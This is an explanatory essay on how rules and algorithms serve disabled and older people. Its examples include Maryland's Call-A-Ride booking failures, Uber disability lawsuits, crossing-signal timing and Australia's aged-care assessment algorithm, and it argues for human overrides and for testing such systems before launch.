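The Maryland Transit Administration runs two services for people it has certified as unable to use ordinary buses. The agency's *Mobility* describes the first, a shared ride from the outer door of one building to the outer door of another. The second, Call-A-Ride, provides same-day trips in ordinary taxis and sedans, for which riders typically pay $3 and the state pays up to $40. Call-A-Ride provided more than 1.4 million rides in the 2025 financial year, or about 3,800 a day.

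Until 9 November 2026, riders booked directly with a transport company. The agency then replaced this with a central phone system and a mobile app. By 13 November, riders said the change had left them stranded at work and made them miss medical appointments (Zawodny, 2026, *Riders with disabilities say MTA’s new paratransit system leaves them stranded*). Older riders said they were struggling to reach appointments and surgery (CBS News, 2026, *MTA's Call-A-Ride program faces major issues*).

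The most detailed account is in WCBM's *Maryland’s $274.5M taxpayer-funded ride program for disabled is broken, user says* (2026). Chris Danielsen, who is blind and is an officer of the National Federation of the Blind of Maryland, booked a ride to work that never came. Days later, drivers rang to say they were waiting for him. He described these faults:

- The round-trip option booked the return journey straight after the drop-off, whatever time he asked for.
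- The system often failed to give details of the driver and car, so passengers could get into the wrong one.
- Other riders told him about missed pickups, scheduling errors and trouble reaching dispatchers.

He added that some passengers use the service to reach dialysis. TJ Smith, the agency's spokesman, said the agency had acted at once and that repairing the app-based service was its "top priority." The contractor, MJ Management Services, referred questions to the agency. Blind and low-vision riders also pressed the agency for an explanation, according to CBS News' *Maryland blind and low-vision residents seek answers over MTA's Call-A-Ride disruptions*.

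Published reports don't settle whether software, staffing or the contractor was at fault. A round-trip option that ignores the requested time is a software or set-up error. A ride that never comes could have the same cause, but it could also mean that no driver was free or that a taxi firm never received the booking.

Two other cities help narrow down the cause of Baltimore's failure. In Washington, the old paratransit contractor stopped work in 2026 and its replacement had to take on about 500 drivers and staff. WMATA (2026) reported in June that the booking systems had kept working. In Sacramento, riders waited for hours after the booking and dispatch software changed, according to CBS News' *Sacramento Regional Transit's paratransit delays caused by new technology*. Baltimore's case looks more like Sacramento's, because the same company had also managed the old service. But that company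 still had to connect the new system to many taxi firms, and this may be where it failed.

The agency invited bids for the contract in August 2022, but had to restart its evaluation after a rival protested and the agency found defects (Maryland Board of Public Works, *Action Agenda*, 2026). One procurement officer left abruptly, a cyberattack locked staff out of documents, and the bid form had left sub-totals out of the price. The board approved the $274.5 million contract without discussion on 19 August 2026 (Maryland Board of Public Works, *After Meeting Agenda Summary*, 2026). The contractor had 60 days to prepare.

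At the same meeting the board also extended the old contract until 3 March 2027. So the agency apparently had authority to pay for the old arrangement for nearly four more months, and it could have let riders choose between the two systems while it fixed the new one. Even a 2% booking failure rate would leave about 77 people a day without a ride, which is a strong reason to test such a system on a few hundred volunteers first.

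One advantage of a central system is that a single dispatcher could search every company's accessible cars at once. Under the old system, UZURV, a company that supplied some of the cars, told riders who needed a wheelchair-accessible vehicle to contact other providers. But the old system also let riders call a second company when the first failed them, and the new one removed that option.

### When a private firm does the public's work

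Riders have fewer rights on Call-A-Ride than on the shared vans. The state treats Call-A-Ride as a premium service, so US paratransit rules, including the ban on prioritizing trips by purpose, cover only the vans. But riders must book the vans in advance, so someone stranded at work can't use one to get home that day.

The agency still can't escape its duties by hiring a company. Under the Transportation Department's rules, a public body that contracts out a service must make sure the firm meets the standards that would apply if the body ran it. The same applies in other cities that pay private cars to carry paratransit riders:

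- New York let selected riders book trips through five taxi or car services, with a subsidy of up to $60 a trip, according to METRO Magazine's *New York Looks Expand E-Hail Paratransit Program*.
- Washington places some trips with other ride providers under a scheme described in WMATA's *Metro Access Paratransit*.
- Boston sometimes offers an Uber or Lyft when a paratransit van is late. A spokeswoman told the Advocate News that the offer is optional, because those drivers don't give the same door-to-door service.

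Boston's approach is the safest, because the rider can insist on the van. Washington was stricter with ride-hailing companies when it started its scheme in 2017, turning them down and choosing two taxi fleets with accessible vehicles. METRO Magazine's *WMATA taps taxi companies for subsidized Md. paratransit services* (2017) reports that disability activists had objected that companies such as Uber lacked vehicles with ramps.

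### The wheelchair bay on a bus

A bus has no scheduler, so the driver has to apply the rule. British buses on local routes must have at least one wheelchair bay, and other passengers may use it when nobody in a wheelchair needs it. The difficulty arises when a wheelchair user needs the bay and someone is already in it.

In February 2012 Doug Paulley, a wheelchair user, tried to board a FirstGroup bus from Wetherby to Leeds. A woman with a child asleep in a pushchair was using the wheelchair bay. The driver asked her to fold the pushchair and move. She said it wouldn't fold, and the driver did not press her further. Paulley waited for the next bus, missed his train and reached his destination about an hour late. FirstGroup's policy was that drivers should ask people to move but could not make them.

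A county court awarded Paulley £5,500, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. In *FirstGroup v Paulley* (2017), the Supreme Court unanimously held that it was not enough for a driver to ask a passenger to move and then give up. A driver who thinks a passenger's refusal to move is unreasonable should consider going further, such as by telling the passenger that they are required to move, or by refusing to drive on for several minutes to pressure them. The court did not say that drivers must put people off the bus. By four votes to three, it refused Paulley damages because nobody could tell whether firmer words would have got him a place.

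The judgment leaves the driver to decide on the spot whether a refusal is unreasonable. Someone who can't safely hold a disabled baby while folding a pushchair has a better reason than someone who doesn't want to wake a child, but a driver in a hurry may well accept either reason.

Total delay alone is a weak reason for stopping the bus. If 40 passengers each wait five minutes, they lose 200 minutes in total, while Paulley lost 60. But this comparison applies only if the person in the wheelchair space never moves. If eight in ten people move as soon as the driver says they must, the driver rarely has to stop the bus. A wheelchair user also has nowhere else to sit, while a person with a folded pushchair usually does. Although FirstGroup is a private company, the *Equality Act 2010* directly requires it to make reasonable adjustments because it provides services to the public.

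### Uber's waiting fees and refusals

Uber charged riders a waiting fee that began two minutes after the car arrived. The rule was the same for everyone, but a rider who had to take apart and load a wheelchair could need five minutes, and would then pay more for the same trip. The US Justice Department sued Uber in November 2021 under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which covers private transport companies as well as public ones.

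Uber settled in July 2022, agreeing to waive the fee for riders who certify that they need more time because of a disability and to credit more than 65,000 people with double the fees they had paid. It also paid about $1.7 million to more than 1,000 riders who had complained and $500,000 to others. The waiver is cheap and requires no diagnosis, but riders have to know that they can ask for it.

If Uber waives a disabled rider's wait fee and stops paying the driver for the extra boarding time, the driver loses money on every rider who boards slowly and has a reason to drive past the next one. Uber can remove that reason by paying the driver for the extra time.

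The department's second suit, filed in September 2025, alleges that drivers routinely turned away people with service dogs or folding wheelchairs, and that some riders paid cleaning fees for their dogs or cancellation fees for trips they never got. It also alleges that drivers refused requests such as sitting in the front seat. The department asked for $125 million for people who had complained. Uber disputes the claims, and the case has not been decided or settled.

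The problem persisted in June 2026, when the National Federation of the Blind (2026) called for public policies that let ride-hailing companies remove drivers who discriminate against blind or deafblind riders. A refusal is hard to prove from the company's data alone, because a driver who cancels after seeing a guide dog leaves the same record as one who cancels because of a flat tyre, unless the app asks the rider what happened.

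### Getting an accessible car

Someone who can't leave their wheelchair needs a car with a ramp or a lift, and an ordinary driver's goodwill is no help to them. US law doesn't require private taxi companies to buy accessible saloon cars, so cities and states have made their own rules:

| Place | Rule | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, first option | Companies send a rising share of all their trips, up to 25%, in accessible vehicles | How many accessible cars are working |
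| New York City, second option | Companies meet 80% of requests for an accessible vehicle within 10 minutes and 90% within 15 | How long riders wait |
| California | Companies pay a small fee on each trip, and can keep money they spend on accessible service if waits are short enough | Money for accessible cars |
| Great Britain | Drivers of taxis and hire cars on a council's accessible list must carry wheelchair users, help them and charge no extra | What drivers do once hailed |

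New York's second option measures what riders care about, but a percentage target doesn't limit how long the remaining riders wait. Suppose 100 people ask for an accessible car, and 80 wait 8 minutes, 10 wait 14 minutes and 10 wait an hour and a half. The company has still met both targets. The ten who wait longest probably live far out, like Hugh, and they may be the same ten every week. A maximum wait, with a free ride or a payment when a company exceeds it, would give the company a reason to shorten those waits too.

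The first option puts accessible cars on the road whether or not passengers need them, so one is more likely to be available nearby. This option costs more because accessible cars are more expensive to buy and run, but a company can't improve its figures by discouraging requests.

The British rule has little effect where few cars are accessible. All of London's black cabs are accessible, but many smaller towns have only a handful of accessible taxis, and some may be doing the school run when a wheelchair user needs one.

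### Seconds of green light

A pedestrian crossing allocates time between people on foot and people in vehicles. British designers have long assumed a walking speed of 1.2 metres a second, which allows 15 seconds to cross 18 metres. Someone who walks at 0.6 metres a second needs 30 seconds, so they are halfway across when the 15 seconds run out.

The assumption fits younger adults. Laura Asher and co-authors (2012) used a national health survey to measure the walking speeds of people in England aged 65 and over, and found averages of 0.9 metres a second for men and 0.8 for women. At 0.8, walking the 18 metres takes 22.5 seconds, so the usual timing is too short for a typical older woman as well as for people with an impairment.

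Giving everyone 30 seconds would solve this, and the delay to traffic can be estimated with a standard formula for cars that arrive at a steady rate:

average delay per car = red time² ÷ (2 × cycle × (1 − *y*))

Here *y* is the rate at which cars arrive divided by the rate at which a queue moves off on green. Suppose the lights repeat every 90 seconds, *y* is 0.4 and 36 cars arrive in each cycle. Traffic has a red light for 25 seconds with the short crossing time and 40 seconds with the long one. The average delay per car rises from 5.8 to 14.8 seconds, because it depends on the square of the red time.

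| Crossing time | Extra delay to traffic |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds in all 40 cycles an hour | 217 car-minutes an hour |
| 30 seconds only in the four cycles when someone slow is crossing | 22 car-minutes an hour |

Extending the crossing time only when someone needs it cuts the added delay to traffic by nine-tenths, and engineers have tried two ways of doing it. Singapore's Green Man+ scheme, which began as a trial in 2009, lets older and disabled people tap a card on the signal post for an extra 3 to 13 seconds, depending on the crossing. Britain's Puffin crossings use sensors to hold traffic at red while anyone is still crossing, up to a limit.

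Only people who have a card and can reach the post get the extra time. Adding 13 seconds to the 15 in this example would also leave someone walking at 0.6 metres a second a little over a metre short. The sensor needs no card, no proof of disability and no decision about who counts as slow. In a British study of 50 sites that converted to Puffin crossings and signals, injury collisions fell by about 17%. That figure covers all road users, so it doesn't show how much slower walkers benefited.

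London also tried keeping the signal green for pedestrians at 18 crossings until a vehicle approached, instead of making them press a button and wait. The city's transport authority reported that this saved pedestrians a total of 1.3 hours a day at an average crossing, with almost no effect on traffic. But the trial changed how long people waited at the kerb, not how long they had to cross, and the authority chose sites with many pedestrians. On a busy main road, a crossing that serves slow walkers well will delay drivers more. A central island where people can stop safely may be better there, if it is wide enough for a wheelchair.

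## Handling people the rule does not fit

A sensor at a pedestrian crossing can hold traffic for someone who walks more slowly than the designers assumed. Home care formulas rarely have anything similar. If a formula gives a woman four hours of help a week when she needs ten, she goes without the other six until someone with the power to correct the mistake notices it.

Arthur and Beryl are invented applicants, both 74. Arthur has motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that control muscles. He walks with a stick now and will probably need help to eat within six months. Beryl has had arthritis for 20 years and also walks with a stick. A questionnaire about what they can do today would give them nearly the same score. A nurse who met them both would put Arthur first, but the rules that Australia adopted in November 2025 would not allow her to.

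### The two algorithms in the Integrated Assessment Tool

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for nursing, personal care and housework for older people in their own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant, for up to three hours in complex cases, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then sets the person's funding level and another sets their priority category.

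There are eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the calculation:

1. what the person can do
2. how well their present help already meets their needs
3. "compounding factors", which make someone harder to support than others with the same abilities and the same help

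The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations (formulas that statisticians fit to data).

The priority algorithm puts people in one of four categories: urgent, high, medium or standard. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025) explains that the algorithm uses facts such as a person's living arrangements and personal circumstances. Funding then goes out by category and date of approval.

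An assessor can type a note that Arthur's hands have weakened since Christmas, but the note won't change his funding level or his priority. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry these free-text notes help the assessor write a support plan but don't go into the algorithm. About 24% of the assessments take place by phone, and Weisenberger (2026) points out in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable* that these applicants never meet the assessor in person.

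Early guidance had promised that assessors could override the tool's result. During preparations for the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove this power, and the department issued the revised manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. Assessors may still depart from the result to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a care home, but they may not move someone from level 3 to level 4. An official called an assessment delegate still legally makes each decision. When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, the department's Julia Atkinson replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly.

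### The department's case for consistency

Greg Pugh, the official in charge of the programme, told senators that the old system gave people with similar needs very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved about 20% to 25% of home care packages at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions it was as high as 60%. Differences in residents' age and health seem unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

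Pugh also pointed to $4 billion of unspent money under the old programme as a sign that some people got more than they needed. That is weaker evidence, because money also goes unspent when people can't find a care worker to hire.

A fixed formula stops assessors' differing opinions about funding from affecting what people receive, but assessors can still score the same answers differently. It also treats Arthur and Beryl the same even though their needs differ. So the case for having no override depends on how well the questions capture people's needs.

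The department built the algorithm on 22,002 trial assessments from 2023. It hired the consultants Taylor Fry, whose report has been released, to check the data. Fewer than 3% of participants (under 660 people) had completed each of the scales for incontinence and depression. The consultants thought this was probably because most people didn't meet the criteria for those scales. Even so, when hardly anyone in the data has a particular combination of problems, there is little evidence for how a formula should treat it. Assessors also rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

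Taylor Fry judged whether the data could support a classification system working alongside human decisions. Their remit didn't cover whether the system could perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker, and they thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before it affected anyone's funding. Their review therefore doesn't support removing the override.

In April 2026, the geriatricians' professional society wrote to ministers that the tool doesn't capture frailty well enough and "under recognises sensory impairment", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. If the society is right, someone who is losing their sight may get a low level whichever assessor they see.

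### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, opened an inquiry in April 2026. Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed it, and in Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) they called for human oversight and accessible review. The Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises its main findings:

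- The department had administered the system unreasonably.
- The law gave assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they thought clinically inappropriate.
- Public information didn't adequately explain how answers turn into results.
- The department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, the scheme in which the government used averaged income figures to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. One called for a route to review, plain-language explanations and published business rules. The other called for a body to audit automated decisions.

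The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A departmental email from October 2025, among the released papers, states that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it isn't a black box. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a regression equation is easy to check once you have it, but the rules left it out. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman couldn't yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

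The Ombudsman didn't test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. So the report is strong evidence that people can't understand or correct a result, but not that the algorithm makes more mistakes than assessors would. The department replied that it had run 22,000 live trials of the questions and used more than 200,000 later assessments to improve the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that those trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

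The Ombudsman recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation but did not commit to acting on it.

### What the review figures can tell

Applicants have 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing for a review. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports the outcomes up to early June 2026:

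| | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests since 1 November 2025 | 989 |
| Requests in the whole of 2024–25, under the old system | 170 |
| Requests finalised | 606 |
| Result changed | 132 |
| Result upheld | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

The listed outcomes add up to 541, which leaves 65 unexplained. Monthly requests rose from about 14 to about 141, or tenfold.

Pugh told senators in mid-2026 that only 0.5% of 212,549 assessments had led to a request for review. But of the results the department either upheld or changed, it changed 59%. That share is high partly because people with a strong case are more likely to persist.

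Neither figure gives the error rate, because nobody knows how many people with a wrong result ask for a review. If one in 20 of them does, the 132 changes suggest about 2,600 wrong results, or 1.2% of assessments. If one in 100 does, there would be about 13,200, or 6%. People who are frail, confused or used to managing without help are probably among the least likely to write to the department within 28 days.

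A review also can't do much for someone in Arthur's position, where the answers are right but the formula misses what matters. The rules don't let a delegate approve a level different from the algorithm's, and a reviewer applies the same rules, so most of the 132 changes were probably corrections to the answers.

### Piecemeal exceptions

The priority categories caused the worst failures. SBS News reported that John Wilson died in late April 2026, three weeks before his funding came through. *Aged care watchdog confirms Labor’s failures hurting older Australians*, a press release from the Nationals, an opposition party, cites Senate evidence that the algorithm rated only 129 of more than 100,000 people urgent. A questionnaire about present abilities measures how severe a person's limitations are, but not how urgently they need help.

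The government has responded with a series of exceptions, while parliament has pushed for something broader:

| Date | Change | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | Priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease | Priority, for that diagnosis only |
| 29 June 2026 | Return of assessments that contain a clear input error | The answers |
| 2 July 2026 | Senate passes an override bill | Level and priority, if it becomes law |
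| Mid-2026 | Escalation of complex cases | The answers |
| January 2027 (expected) | Review route for exceptional circumstances | Depends on its terms |

Arthur now has a pathway, but a woman whose rare muscle disease progresses just as fast doesn't. A rule based on the rate of decline would cover both without a new announcement for each diagnosis.

The bill goes much further. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, it would let a qualified assessor overturn a result that understates someone's needs or priority. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they think the algorithm was wrong. The Greens, the Coalition and Pocock jointly sponsored it, and the Greens celebrated the vote that day in *Labor's failed aged care reforms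 cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). But the bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority, and the Ombudsman was still asking for such a law in October.

The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) sets out a wide inquiry that also covers fees, prices and hospitals. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) gives two of the committee's recommendations, which are to review what older people pay towards their care and to let clinicians override the algorithms. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026), from the health technology blog Yesil Science, adds that the interim report attributes severe delays to faulty scoring. Scoring is unlikely to be the only cause. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* counted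 about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, before the new programme had scored anyone.

The government has also set aside $18.1 million to review and refine both algorithms, and an independent review should report in the first half of 2027. The exceptional-circumstances route will matter more to individuals, but it will add little to the existing escalation process if its reviewer can change only the answers.

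### Arkansas and Idaho

Two American states had already tried to set home care hours by formula. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas's Medicaid home care programme used their own judgement to decide how much help each client got, up to 56 hours a week. The state then gave the nurses a long questionnaire, and software used about 60 of the answers to sort clients into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Hours rose for some clients and fell sharply for others, including Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and went from 56 hours to 32.

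Clients who asked why their hours had been cut got no useful answer from the nurses, who didn't know how the software worked. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and its lawyers discovered during the case that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes. Anyone with the formula and a few test cases could have found these coding errors before any client lost hours.

Arkansas's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the cuts in 2017, and in May 2018 a county judge struck the rule down because the state had not given the public proper notice that a formula would replace the nurses' judgement. The ruling protected the clients but didn't settle whether the formula was fair. The state moved to a different assessment in 2019.

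Idaho used a formula to set budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities and at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process, and that people needed a fairer way to challenge their budgets.

Unlike Arkansas, Australia openly authorised its formula through parliament. Australian applicants therefore have fewer arguments to make in court, so the lack of an override matters more.

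### Australia's plan for disability budgets

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for disabled Australians, most of whom are under 65. Planners have traditionally assessed each request and funded what is "reasonable and necessary". Disabled people have long complained that the outcome depends too much on the planner and on who can afford good medical reports.

The agency that runs the scheme announced in September 2025 that it would use a structured interview called I-CAN, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs. The interview takes about three hours and covers how often a person needs support in each part of life, and how much. A calculation based on the results sets the whole budget, and the person has more freedom over how to spend it. Participants would no longer need to pay for expert reports, which should help people with little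 money. But people with unusual conditions often use these reports to show that the standard questions miss something.

Guardian Australia reported in December 2025, from an internal briefing, that staff would have no discretion to amend the calculated budget. The appeal tribunal could send a person back for another assessment but could not set a different budget. If the person gives the same answers at the second interview and the calculation is unchanged, the budget will be the same.

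I-CAN scores have no legal force on their own. Amendments passed in 2024 created the new type of plan but left the assessment method and the formula to separate legal instruments. The agency had aimed to start in mid-2026. In early July the government was taking further NDIS legislation through parliament. World Socialist Web Site's *Australia* (2026), which strongly opposes the legislation, predicted that the government would force it through despite thousands of submissions to a Senate inquiry. The old "reasonable and necessary" test applies to participants until the agency moves them to the new framework, so they should check which framework their decision letter cites.

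The previous government dropped a similar plan for compulsory independent assessments in 2021, after state ministers refused to support it.

### What an override gains and loses

Suppose a formula assigns levels to 1,000 people and places 40 too low and 20 too high. Assessors, who can override the formula without restriction, correct 30 of the 40 and five of the 20, but they also raise 65 people who were already at the right level, because the applicant was persuasive or the assessor felt sorry for them. A second reviewer might block 52 of those 65 increases, along with three of the 30 justified ones.

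| Design | People with too little | People with too much | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Assessor decides alone | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Second reviewer must agree | 13 | 28 | 41 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how an override can help most of the people who need it and still produce more errors overall. If too little care is three times as bad as too much, the unrestricted override does better than no override. The second reviewer does best with or without that weighting.

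Moving up one funding level in Support at Home adds about $9,600 a year on average, so raising 65 people one level by mistake costs about $625,000 a year. That would fund 58 people at the lowest level.

An override that can only raise results, as the one in the Senate's bill is described, pushes spending up. The assessor meets the applicant but never the people further down the queue who will wait longer. But a power to lower results would frighten applicants into hiding what they can do. It seems better to let assessors only raise results and to set a budget for the increases.

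In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about children at risk see a computer-generated score, which they can override, before they decide whether to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and co-authors (2020) studied a period when a fault made some of the scores wrong, and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong ones. Hao-Fei Cheng and co-authors (2022) found that the gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation was 9% under the staff's decisions, and would have been 20% if staff had followed the algorithm alone.

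Alex Albright studied a 2011 Kentucky law that made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate risk scores. Judges overrode that default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level.

One likely reason for the difference is that the Allegheny staff had information the algorithm lacked, including what the caller had just told them. An assessor who has spent three hours with someone also has such information, but one who has spoken to them by phone for 40 minutes has less of it. Neither study concerned care budgets, where applicants have more reason to argue for a higher result.

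Overrides can also favour people with articulate relatives. Suppose 20 of the 40 people placed too low have a son or daughter who will press the assessor, and 20 live alone. If the assessor corrects 18 of the first group and 12 of the second, the override helps both groups but creates a gap between them that didn't exist under the formula. Assessors can narrow it by asking everyone the same closing question, such as "What have we missed?", and by starting overrides themselves instead of waiting for a complaint.

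### Whom people want to decide

In nine studies, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) found that people generally preferred a human to a machine for making moral decisions, including medical ones, even when the machine's decision turned out well. People objected less when the machine only advised a person.

The preference weakens when people think about human bias. Bigman and co-authors (2021) ran four studies about triage during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore. Participants who had read about racial or economic inequality in medical outcomes were more willing to have an algorithm choose who gets treatment. This fits the department's argument about postcodes and assessors, and it might persuade more people than a reference to clinically validated tools.

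In a British survey about allocating donor livers, Max Drezga-Kleiminger and co-authors (2023) found that 69% of 172 people considered the use of AI acceptable. Respondents expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than humans, but worried that it would miss important nuances. They valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency in a decision-maker more than empathy. The sample was small, and participants were judging hypothetical scenarios, not waiting for care themselves.

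People seem to want a consistent rule that somebody can correct. In an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and co-authors (2018), people forecasting students' test scores were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was tiny. A token override could therefore also make people accept a bad formula.

### Building the exceptions into the design

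A designer can write the grounds for an override before the rule goes live. For a care budget, three would cover most cases: the person is getting worse quickly, they have a need the questions don't cover, or one of their answers is misleading. The third would help people with multiple sclerosis who were assessed on a good day.

The assessor should then write two or three sentences that link the ground to what the person can't do. Another official can check a reason like "Arthur could dress himself in March and can't now", but not one like "Arthur's daughter is very worried". Much of this process already exists, because the IAT prompts assessors for a reason when they recommend one of the permitted short-term services, and the department monitors those overrides.

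A second reviewer could read the reasons and free-text notes within a few days. If assessors asked for an override in 5% of Australia's 40,000 monthly assessments, there would be 2,000 requests a month. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 1,000 hours, or a little over 1% of assessors' time if an ordinary assessment takes two hours. Those hours could otherwise go to 500 assessments for people in the queue. In urgent cases, the override should take effect at once and the second review should follow.

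A log of overrides also shows where the rule is wrong. If 50 assessors override it because of rapid decline, the designers should add a question about rapid decline so that later applicants in that situation don't need an override.

The applicant needs an explanation specific enough to reveal a mistake. A good letter would list the answers that decided the result and those that would have changed it: "You are at level 4. We recorded that you don't need help at night. If you do, you may qualify for level 5." Beryl's neighbour could spot the error in that letter. A letter that names only the level and the section of the rules leaves nothing to check. If someone can't read the letter, the service should ring them or send an advocate.

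An appeal should go to someone who can change the result as well as the answers it was based on. It also has to help people before it is decided, because someone who can't wash or eat without help can't wait three months for a ruling. Under US Medicaid rules, if a client asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect, the state generally has to continue the existing services until the decision. The state may try to recover the cost if the client loses, which probably deters some people with good cases.

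New applicants have no old services to continue, so they need a temporary award. In Support at Home, paying 1,000 appellants one extra level for three months would cost about $2.4 million if they all lost. Some people would appeal just to get the extra money. The service could limit this by giving interim help only when an assessor or doctor confirms that waiting would do harm. A doctor could confirm this for Arthur in one phone call.

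## Testing the rule and monitoring its effects

An appeal corrects one person's result, usually after that person has gone without help for a while. Testing can find the same fault before anybody depends on the rule. A public body can run four checks, in this order:

| Check | What to compare | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay past requests | The order the rule gives, and who really got the service and when | How staff and users will react |
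| Silent run on live requests | The rule's list each week, and the list staff work from | Whether people who would move up do better |
| Staged launch | Sites using the rule, and sites still waiting to start, over the same months | Slow changes, such as users learning which answers score points |
| Monitoring | Waits and outcomes each month, by group and urgency class | What would have happened without the rule |

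### Before the rule decides anything

Suppose a clinic runs last year's 5,000 requests through a new points score. The software should get only what staff knew on the day of each request. If staff recorded a patient's learning disability in June, using it for her March request would make the score look better than it will be in practice. The clinic can then ask a doctor to rank the 50 patients whose places changed most, without telling the doctor which order came from the software. It can also calculate the price of fairness on its own requests.

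The clinic should also test the rule under the conditions of a bad year. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), which studied scoring in public welfare systems in two countries, recommends testing how groups' relative chances change when supply shrinks. In the clinic with 40 slots, putting four urgent disabled people in the wrong tier did little harm until a staff shortage cut the slots to ten. Moon and Guha's ratio makes such a change easy to spot.

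In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the software handles live requests but the staff who book patients don't see its results. *The silent trial* shows why good results on past data aren't enough, using a model that predicts which infants have a blocked kidney. On past data the model scored 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On new patients it scored 0.50. The infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of new patients. A hospital that redesigned its referral form could make a points score unreliable in the same way.

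The silent run should also record how often a field is blank and how often the software can't score a patient. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists both as things to measure at this stage, and disabled people will probably be over-represented in both counts.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how NHS staff ran software designed to move suspicious chest X-rays up the queue, without showing radiologists its output. The team used the results to choose the settings. When a waiting-list algorithm is tested this way, someone should still read its ranking each week. If a very sick patient whom staff have left waiting is at the top, a doctor needs the authority to step in.

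There is little official guidance on how long a silent run should last or what counts as passing. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found that hospitals run these trials in very different ways. A public body should therefore write down its pass mark before it sees the results.

Six clinics might start using the rule two at a time, three months apart, in an order drawn by lot. The clinics that had not yet started would provide the comparison that the Barts programme lacked. This comparison works badly if the clinics share an operating theatre, because moving a patient up at one clinic can then delay patients at another.

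### Comparing people who are equally urgent

Three hypothetical clinics each have 100 disabled patients, 60 of them urgent, and 400 other patients, 80 of them urgent. An urgent patient who waits two weeks has a 5% chance of an emergency admission while waiting, and each further week adds 3.5 percentage points. For routine patients the chance is 2%, however long they wait.

| Disabled patients / others | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
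|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait, in weeks | 10 / 10 | 9 / 10 | 6 / 10 |
| Average wait of those recorded as urgent | 8 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Average wait of those recorded as routine | 13 / 12 | 12 / 12 | 12 / 12 |
| Emergency admissions per 100 patients | 16 / 3 | 14 / 3 | 4 / 3 |

Clinic A would pass a test that compares average waits, even though its urgent disabled patients wait four times as long as its other urgent patients. Clinic C treats equally urgent people alike but would fail the test, because its disabled patients wait less on average, since a larger share of them are urgent.

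Clinic B would pass a comparison of waiting times within each urgency class. But its staff have put 30 of the 60 urgent disabled patients in the routine class, perhaps because of diagnostic overshadowing, and those patients wait 12 weeks like everyone else in that class. The mistake shows up only in emergency admissions. In Clinic B's routine class, 18% of disabled patients have an emergency admission, compared with 2% of the others.

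A service has to look at what happened to people while they waited, as well as how long they waited. A hospital can count missed care and patients who got worse. A paratransit operator can count late arrivals and refused trips, and ask a sample of riders which journeys they didn't make.

Averages have concealed gaps like this in practice. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use search software to shortlist job seekers. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which isn't a significant difference. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, the agency shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men.

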